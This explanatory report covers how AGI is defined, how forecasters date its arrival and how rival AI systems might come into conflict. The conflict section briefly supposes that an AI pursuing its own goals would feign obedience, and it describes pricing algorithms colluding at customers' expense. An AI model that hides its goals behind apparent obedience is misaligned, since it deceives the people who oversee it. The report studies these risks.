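# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and whether rival AI systems would come into conflict

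## What AGI, a timeline and a conflict between AI systems mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Some forecasters expect AGI in 2027 or 2028. Some writers on AI also think that several advanced systems built around the same time could fight one another. Timing matters to this possibility because AI systems can clash as rivals only if more than one is powerful at the same time.

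People often mean different things by AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such declarations premature that same month. Huang and Legg could agree about what GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, if they define the term differently.

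### Where forecasters set the bar

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, splits the question of when AGI might arrive into milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of these, the automated coder, as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone while its engineers were still very useful, as long as losing the AI would hurt the company more.

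*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher by the same kind of choice. A company has one once it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The highest of the group's three bars is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses "AGI" in its charts to mean this highest bar.

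The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. No human meets this standard, since nobody is a top-decile lawyer, accountant and software engineer at once. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A model that its maker kept in house would therefore not count as AGI, though it could count as an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher.

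LEAP's test concerns the economy, while other definitions concern cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes the two. It sets its bar at the cognitive abilities that a well-educated individual often has, and makes no direct prediction about automation. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, also defines AGI by cognition. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests. His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind try to make the broad idea measurable by offering a taxonomy of human cognition for comparing AI systems with people.

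Legg sets a lower bar for AGI, which he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He now also calls this "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his next level, full AGI, as including exceptional feats such as creating new scientific theories or symphonies, with superintelligence after that. To pass his test for minimal AGI, a system must first complete all the typical human tasks. Teams with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point.

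Some definitions of AGI require a machine to match human performance without specifying which humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this omission as their decisive weakness. It lets anyone who claims to have achieved AGI pick a flattering comparison.

The differences matter most for systems whose abilities are uneven. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that designs experiments, writes the code and interprets the results better than any of its scientists, but cannot do a messy office job. It loses track of who promised what, does not learn a client's habits over several months, and follows whichever instruction came last when two managers contradict each other.

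| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Yes | The company would miss its code more than its engineers' |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Yes | It beats the best human team at research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | No | Office work falls within "virtually all" cognitive tasks |
| LEAP's AGI | No | It fails in whole occupations, whatever it costs |
| Hassabis's AGI | Probably not | It lacks part of the human range, though it might pass the Einstein Test |
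| Legg's minimal AGI | No | Most people can manage such work |

The system does not fit on Legg's scale, because it can produce the kind of scientific theories expected of full AGI without having reached minimal AGI. A forecaster who expects this system in 2027 and one who expects no AGI before 2040 may therefore have no disagreement.

Differences in definition explain much of the disagreement over dates, but not all of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than their median date for the full automation of labour. Changes of wording within a single definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very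 different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a set of probabilities for different arrival dates, although headlines usually give a single year. That year is normally the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A median of 2030 means a 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2030.

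LEAP's survey from the spring of 2026 is a good one to practise on. The panel first estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The panel then estimated when this would happen, if it does: the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. So the middle half of the probability covers 26 years. Nor is 2050 the date by which these experts think AGI as likely as not, because the second answer leaves out the 20% chance that it does not come this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about 40% by 2050, and the total reaches one half only in the later 2050s. (The sum is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

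The most likely year in a forecast is usually earlier than the median. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive decades after the most likely year, so the probabilities trail off slowly into later years. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. Her most likely year is 2028 and her median is 2030, and she could honestly quote either. Aigazine reports that a forecast Legg published in 2009 had its most likely date in the mid-2020s, while its expected value, the average weighted by probability, was closer to 2028.

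Many forecasts also come with a condition. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, *assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown*. Converting this to an unconditional forecast requires an estimate of the chance of a slowdown. If someone gave 60% on that assumption, and thought there was a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027, the unconditional probability would be 45%. The condition matters because Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause. If they get one, a missed date will not count against their forecast. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, since a government can learn little from an unconditional probability about whether its own actions would change the outcome.

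Genewein and colleagues warn that even a careful median may be a poor guide to decisions when growth compounds. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the true rate could be anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold, the low and high cases differ by a factor of about a million after ten years.

### Time horizon, capabilities index and uplift

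Arguments about when AGI will arrive rely on a few measurements. One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the AI works. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series of time horizons, for software tasks. In May 2026 it estimated that a preview version of Anthropic's model Mythos had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed at about four in five tasks that take an expert roughly three hours. The model's 50% time horizon would be longer.

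Forecasters pick a horizon that they think would be enough and count the doublings needed to reach it. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his requirement for an automated coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year. Going from three hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over nine doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's estimate at the time, that is about three years. The doubling time deserves more debate than the required horizon, because returning to his earlier doubling time of 5.5 months would add more than a year, while returning to the three-year requirement would add only about six months.

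A capabilities index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark becomes less useful once models score near the top, because scores of 98% and 99% on an easy test do not show how far apart two models are. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. Because both took the medium test, both models and all three tests can be placed on one scale. The points on that scale have no natural unit, so a gain of ten does not mean "twice as capable". Lifland and colleagues infer that each recent ECI point has raised productivity in AI research by a larger factor than earlier points did.

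Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. An engineer who finishes a four-day job in two days with AI has an uplift of two. AI progress as a whole speeds up by less, because research also has to wait for experiments. If half of a project's time goes on coding and half on waiting for training runs, doubling the speed of coding saves a quarter of the total, which makes the project 1.33 times as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is much more significant than staff being 1.7 times as productive.

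### What counts as a conflict

Groups of AI systems can go wrong in several ways, and only some of them resemble conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the systems' goals and by whether people want the systems to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among systems that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both copies aimed to clear the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. More capable systems should have less trouble with this, at least when they have time to communicate.

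Conflict arises between systems whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome of such a situation that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have done better without any other doing worse. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing are all examples. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a lake, a pasture or the burden of controlling pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Unlike miscoordination, conflict may get worse as the systems become more capable.

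Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins in local duopolies rose by 28%, at drivers' expense.

People who predict that AI systems will fight mean something narrower than what Hammond and colleagues call "conflict". They mean that systems will attack or sabotage each other, or seize each other's resources, when some agreement would have left every party better off. Ordinary competition need not involve this. If two AI agents bid for a contract and one loses, nothing is wasted. But if each first spends heavily on hacking the other's bid, both may end up poorer than if they had drawn lots.

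The Pareto definition can exclude an attack that the victim would surely call a conflict. Suppose a system destroys its rival without losing anything and has a use for everything the rival owned. No bargain could have made one of them better off without making the other worse off, so the definition doesn't count this as a conflict. In practice, an attacker almost always loses something. A peaceful surrender would have spared the winner that loss and left the loser no worse off, so most conquests do count as conflicts.

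Wars that people fight with AI weapons differ from conflicts between AI systems. Companies such as Palantir have already built military planning tools from language models, but the dispute is still between governments, which can end it. AI agents that act for rival owners are a harder case. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can faithfully serve their principals, the people or bodies they act for, and still clash if the principals' interests diverge. Making each agent more obedient would not prevent such a clash, though a deal between the owners might. If AIs instead pursue goals of their own, which their makers neither chose nor endorse, obedience would remove the problem, but a deal between the owners would not bind the AIs. Outsiders may struggle to tell which kind of conflict they are watching, because an AI with its own goals has good reason to appear obedient.

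A conflict also requires at least two parties strong enough to resist each other. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system has enough power to get its way against all the others combined. In a multipolar outcome, several systems share power and none can overrule the rest. A developer can run one model as millions of instances, but they amount to a single power if they all pursue one goal or all answer to one owner. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. Such a society would be multipolar if its members had different goals or different owners and none could dominate, but it could equally be one company's product and therefore a single power.

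## What surveys, forecasting panels and laboratory heads predict, and how past forecasts fared

Median dates for human-level AI run from 2027 to 2116. AI researchers and professional forecasters who answer large surveys mostly give dates in the 2040s or later, while the heads of AI laboratories and a few specialist groups expect it within about three years. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because they were made at different times. Every large survey took place before November 2026, when METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led the AI Futures Project to move its dates much earlier.

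### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), probably the largest survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023. Their combined answers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues undisrupted. A year earlier the 50% date had been 2060, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Four groups of experts who answered a similar questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 had put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050, so the 2023 estimate is close to theirs despite a decade of rapid progress.

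The 2023 survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that some researchers were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

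The two dates should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could also take over every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions ask what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them. Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but as a group they gave answers 69 years apart to nearly the same question. Perhaps "task" suggests something short and well specified, while "occupation" suggests the responsibility and improvisation involved in being a surgeon or a head teacher. The word "occupation" may also remind people of laws, unions and wary customers, even though the question leaves these out.

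The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the 10% date was 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Wording therefore affected researchers' long-run forecasts far more than their views on whether human-level AI might come soon. The late dates are also unstable. The median for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey, and it moved by 48 years in the fourteen months between the two surveys. Few respondents can have had firm reasons for choosing one distant decade over another.

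Even with fixed wording, the published date depends on statistical choices. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each researcher supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve through each researcher's three points, then combines thousands of curves into one. If three researchers had medians of 2030, 2045 and 2200, the median of those dates would be 2045 and the mean 2092. Such choices matter more when researchers disagree more, and AI Impacts found that they disagreed a great deal.

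In December 2024 AI Impacts polled over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. That is slightly later than the 2050 date from the 2023 survey, even though AI improved quickly in the year between.

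### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth survey of its LEAP panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's AI experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and a median date of 2050 if it comes. Its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, also gave 80%, and the institute reports their median date as 2047. The superforecasters' answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

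Superforecasters used to expect AGI much later. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which about 30 of them estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median probability was 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. But in 2023 Samotsvety, another group of very successful forecasters, gave AGI a 28% chance by 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Samotsvety's members had engaged much more deeply with AI, but also that the group attracts people who are already interested in it. Their higher estimate could reflect greater knowledge of AI or this selection effect.

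In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all their questions came from disagreement between experts, and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. They also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence.

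On Metaculus, a platform where anyone can enter forecasts, the crowd expected AGI sooner than LEAP's experts did. Longterm Wiki reports that the platform's combined forecast in early 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, and that the median forecast in 2020 was 50 years away. The 2026 figures are second-hand, many months old and given without a definition of AGI, so they deserve less weight than the LEAP results.

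Croxton (2026) reported on 19 November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This is the most recent change by a forecasting group.

### The heads of the laboratories

By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his forecast twice during 2026, according to a Chinese report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he said at Stanford's business school that it was three to five years away, give or take one. In October he told The Wall Street Journal it was two to three years away, which Kanchwala also reports.

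Hassabis moved his forecast from between mid-2029 and mid-2031 to between late 2028 and late 2029. The early end came forward by about eight months and the late end by about twenty, so he also became more certain. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, treats the technical reason for the change as an open question. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that he also runs. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and it reports that its software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model of molecular structure, on the hardest cases of drug-like molecules binding to proteins. That is evidence of progress in one science, but AGI would have to cover the full range of human thought. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports Hassabis's view that AGI will have to reason more consistently than current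 models and come up with original ideas. His forecast therefore assumes that researchers will close these gaps within two or three years.

Shane Legg's forecast has hardly changed since 2009, when he expected AGI in about 2028. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Hassabis, who works at the same company, gives similar dates, but Legg's definition of AGI is considerably less demanding.

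| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it covers | Forecast | Made before the evidence of November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 | Yes |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2031 | Yes |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that beats top-decile professionals at desk work | Median 2050, if this century (80%) | Yes |
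| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if this century (80%) | Yes |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | No |
| Sentinel | Reported in November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | No |
| Legg | November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | Over 50% before 2028 | No |

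The later forecasts in the table come from a few individuals and small groups who already expected AGI early, and no one has polled a large panel since November. The table's twenty-year gap therefore overstates how far the evidence of November moved opinion. Comparing the same forecasters over time is fairer. Sentinel's date moved by about three years, and Kokotajlo, who had given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, now expects one in 2027.

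### From Herbert Simon to the survey of 2016

AI has a long history of forecasts that proved much too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. Self-driving car companies made aggressive promises between 2017 and 2022, and some have since given up.

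These failures suggest that people who build AI can be overconfident, but researchers as a group have forecast better. In 2016, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to playing Angry Birds. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events up to 2023 and concluded that, on the broadest view, the experts got the pace of progress "just right". Some milestones they expected had not been reached, while AI that could write a high-school essay surprised the public.

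Forecasts for 2025 were also fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They underestimated scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and greatly underestimated them on Cybench, a test of hacking (62%, 82%). They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (88%, 81%).

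### The underestimates of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for the end of 2026 fared much worse. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own predictions and those of several other groups against what had happened in the previous 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
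| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
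| A famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026, if the solution holds |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, so the typical panel member was further off. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and by a small margin. Todd thinks that someone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. His only forecast that may prove too high is his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026.

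He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. While a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a score that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to later go from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%. A forecast that adds a few points a year to a low score will be far too low within two years.

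LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon are a clear example of the first mistake. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024, but has doubled about every four months since. At the recent rate, it would reach over six hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at just over three hours.

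Almost nobody expected AI to progress so fast in mathematics. In September 2026 it seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the researchers' median of 2054 was 28 years too late. The LEAP experts came closer. Their median forecast, which Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025, was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough,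 in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

People who run AI companies have done worse on other scorecards. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 of the most publicized predictions about AI. By September 2026 five had been settled, and only one of them, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, had come true. In the four that had not, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

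This conflicts with Todd's verdict less than it seems to, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of programmers began to say in December 2025 that AI agents were really good, and by mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Altman's and Amodei's forecasts seem to have been roughly a year too early, unlike Musk's and Hinton's. The ledger's 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, since it rests on five settled cases that were chosen for being high-profile.

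Todd's rule for company leaders can be read in at least two ways when applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years. If things take up to three times as long as such people say, the forecast becomes two to nine years, and AGI would arrive between late 2028 and 2035. If things are up to one year late however far ahead the forecast looks, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030. Forecasts that look only a few months ahead cannot show which reading is right. What Simon predicted would happen within twenty years has still not happened after more than sixty.

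### How *AI 2027* compares with events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario in more detail than most forecasters do. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and gave each measurable one a pace. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65 in February 2026.

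- **Benchmarks:** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, which is 2.5 points of a predicted 13.
- **Money:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI got there in October.
- **Coding speed-up:** AI was speeding up research programming less than the scenario assumed, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. The error lay largely in the starting point.
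- **Time horizon:** The pace was either 1.04 or 0.66. The original graph contained an error, and the answer depends on whether one grades the curve they published or the one that their model implied.

Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions proved accurate. It predicted that personal-assistant agents would be able to order food but would not become widely used, and that coding agents would quietly change how programmers worked.

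The figure of 0.65 also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, and their overall results ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, though they consider this a worse guide. By July 2026, newer data had raised their preferred figure to about 0.75. In October, Todd put it at 0.7 to 0.9 and ranked the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Actual revenue was by then far ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure that month was about $65 billion.

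Dividing the scenario's time spans by the pace of progress gives revised dates. The scenario's takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At a pace of 0.75, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even the later range was too early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. Allowing for that gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

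Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but have since added a note that their medians were later. They therefore expected events to fall behind their scenario, so a pace below 1 does not mean that their forecast failed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their own dates both later and earlier. By January 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timeline, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can automate coding had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both medians moved earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 according to the AI Futures Project. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in August. The jump came in November. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the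 one they now infer at under 4%.

Forecasts swung with the mood of the field. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, and published it just as they began to shorten. Such reversals make a forecaster's shift toward earlier or later dates over a few months weak evidence about when AGI will come. The dates that thoughtful forecasters return to over several years are a better guide, and the *AI 2027* forecasters have kept returning to around 2027 to 2032.

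### How far a good record on benchmarks counts

Todd's results favour the forecasters who expect AGI soon, but by less than the number of hits and misses suggests, because the errors on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon mostly came from one misjudgement, that progress would fall back towards its pace before 2024. Someone who knew nothing about AGI but assumed that the faster trend would continue would have beaten nearly everyone on all three. The same person would be wrong on every measure if the trend broke.

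Benchmarks also cover the kind of work that suits AI best. Wiblin explains that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce whatever worked. Computers can check code and mathematics this way, but most definitions of AGI also include work they can't check, such as managing a shop or calming an angry client. Revenue, which also beat most forecasts, is better evidence in this respect because customers pay for what is useful to them.

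A good benchmark record does almost nothing to settle how much ability amounts to AGI. A forecast of AGI depends on both how fast AI will improve and how far it has to go, and people who agree about the speed can still differ by decades because they disagree about the distance. LEAP's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and AGI, if it comes, around 2050. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will reach the eight-hour mark around the end of 2026, some three years before their date. Moving their AGI date forward by the same three years gives 2047. To arrive at 2028, they would also have to give up the belief that about twenty years separate AI that does a day's programming from AI that can do nearly all desk work. No result so far has tested that belief directly. The mathematics results come closest, because many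 people expected a long gap between solving set problems and having new ideas, and it turned out to be very short.

Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. Todd ranks them below the experts for the past 18 months, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years before the experts did, and their AGI date was also earlier. The public still expected eight-hour tasks in 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panel members twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 against that of past technologies on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, about twice as much as the experts', though most people in both groups hardly changed their answer.

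Effects on GDP and employment have stayed small, as most forecasters expected. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and it has. Even $100 billion a year in revenue is less than a thousandth of world output. Todd made this prediction while arguing that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so the calm job market is not the proof against fast forecasts that some people take it to be. It will be stronger evidence against them if it lasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If such a system had been on sale for two years, office employment would be unlikely to look normal at the end of the decade.

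## The case for AGI within about two years

Most people who expect AGI by the end of 2028 think it will come from automating AI research. In their view, AI is already close to doing this research, and its measured abilities are rising steeply. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Once it can also choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a company could set a huge number of copies to work on better algorithms. Those algorithms would make the copies more capable, so they would find the next improvements sooner and AI's abilities would rise even faster.

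This route initially requires less of AI than AGI does, since an AI researcher need not be able to manage a shop. But AI that can do research must then learn to do everything else, and Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of faster research is not evidence that this step will be easy.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simplest forecast extends METR's time-horizon trend. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and times them, then runs an AI agent six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It fits a curve to the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success.

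The older seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered 12 models from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old set. In April 2026, Lifland used a doubling time of four and a half months, slightly longer than Kokotajlo's.

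A three-hour horizon would have to double about 9.4 times to reach Kokotajlo's bar of 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes four months, counting from April 2026, it would reach that bar around June 2029. Other assumptions give quite different dates.

| Assumption changed | When the horizon is long enough |
|---|---|
| None (four-month doubling, 2,000 hours) | June 2029 |
| Doubling every seven months | Autumn 2031 |
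| Doubling every 89 days | Summer 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | May 2028 |
| An automated coder needs only a month's work (167 hours) | March 2028 |

None of these dates falls in 2027. To reach 2,000 hours by the end of that year, the horizon would have to double about every two months. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach only 96 hours by then, about two and a half weeks of work. Anyone who uses time horizons to predict an automated coder in 2027 must therefore assume faster doubling or a threshold below 2,000 hours.

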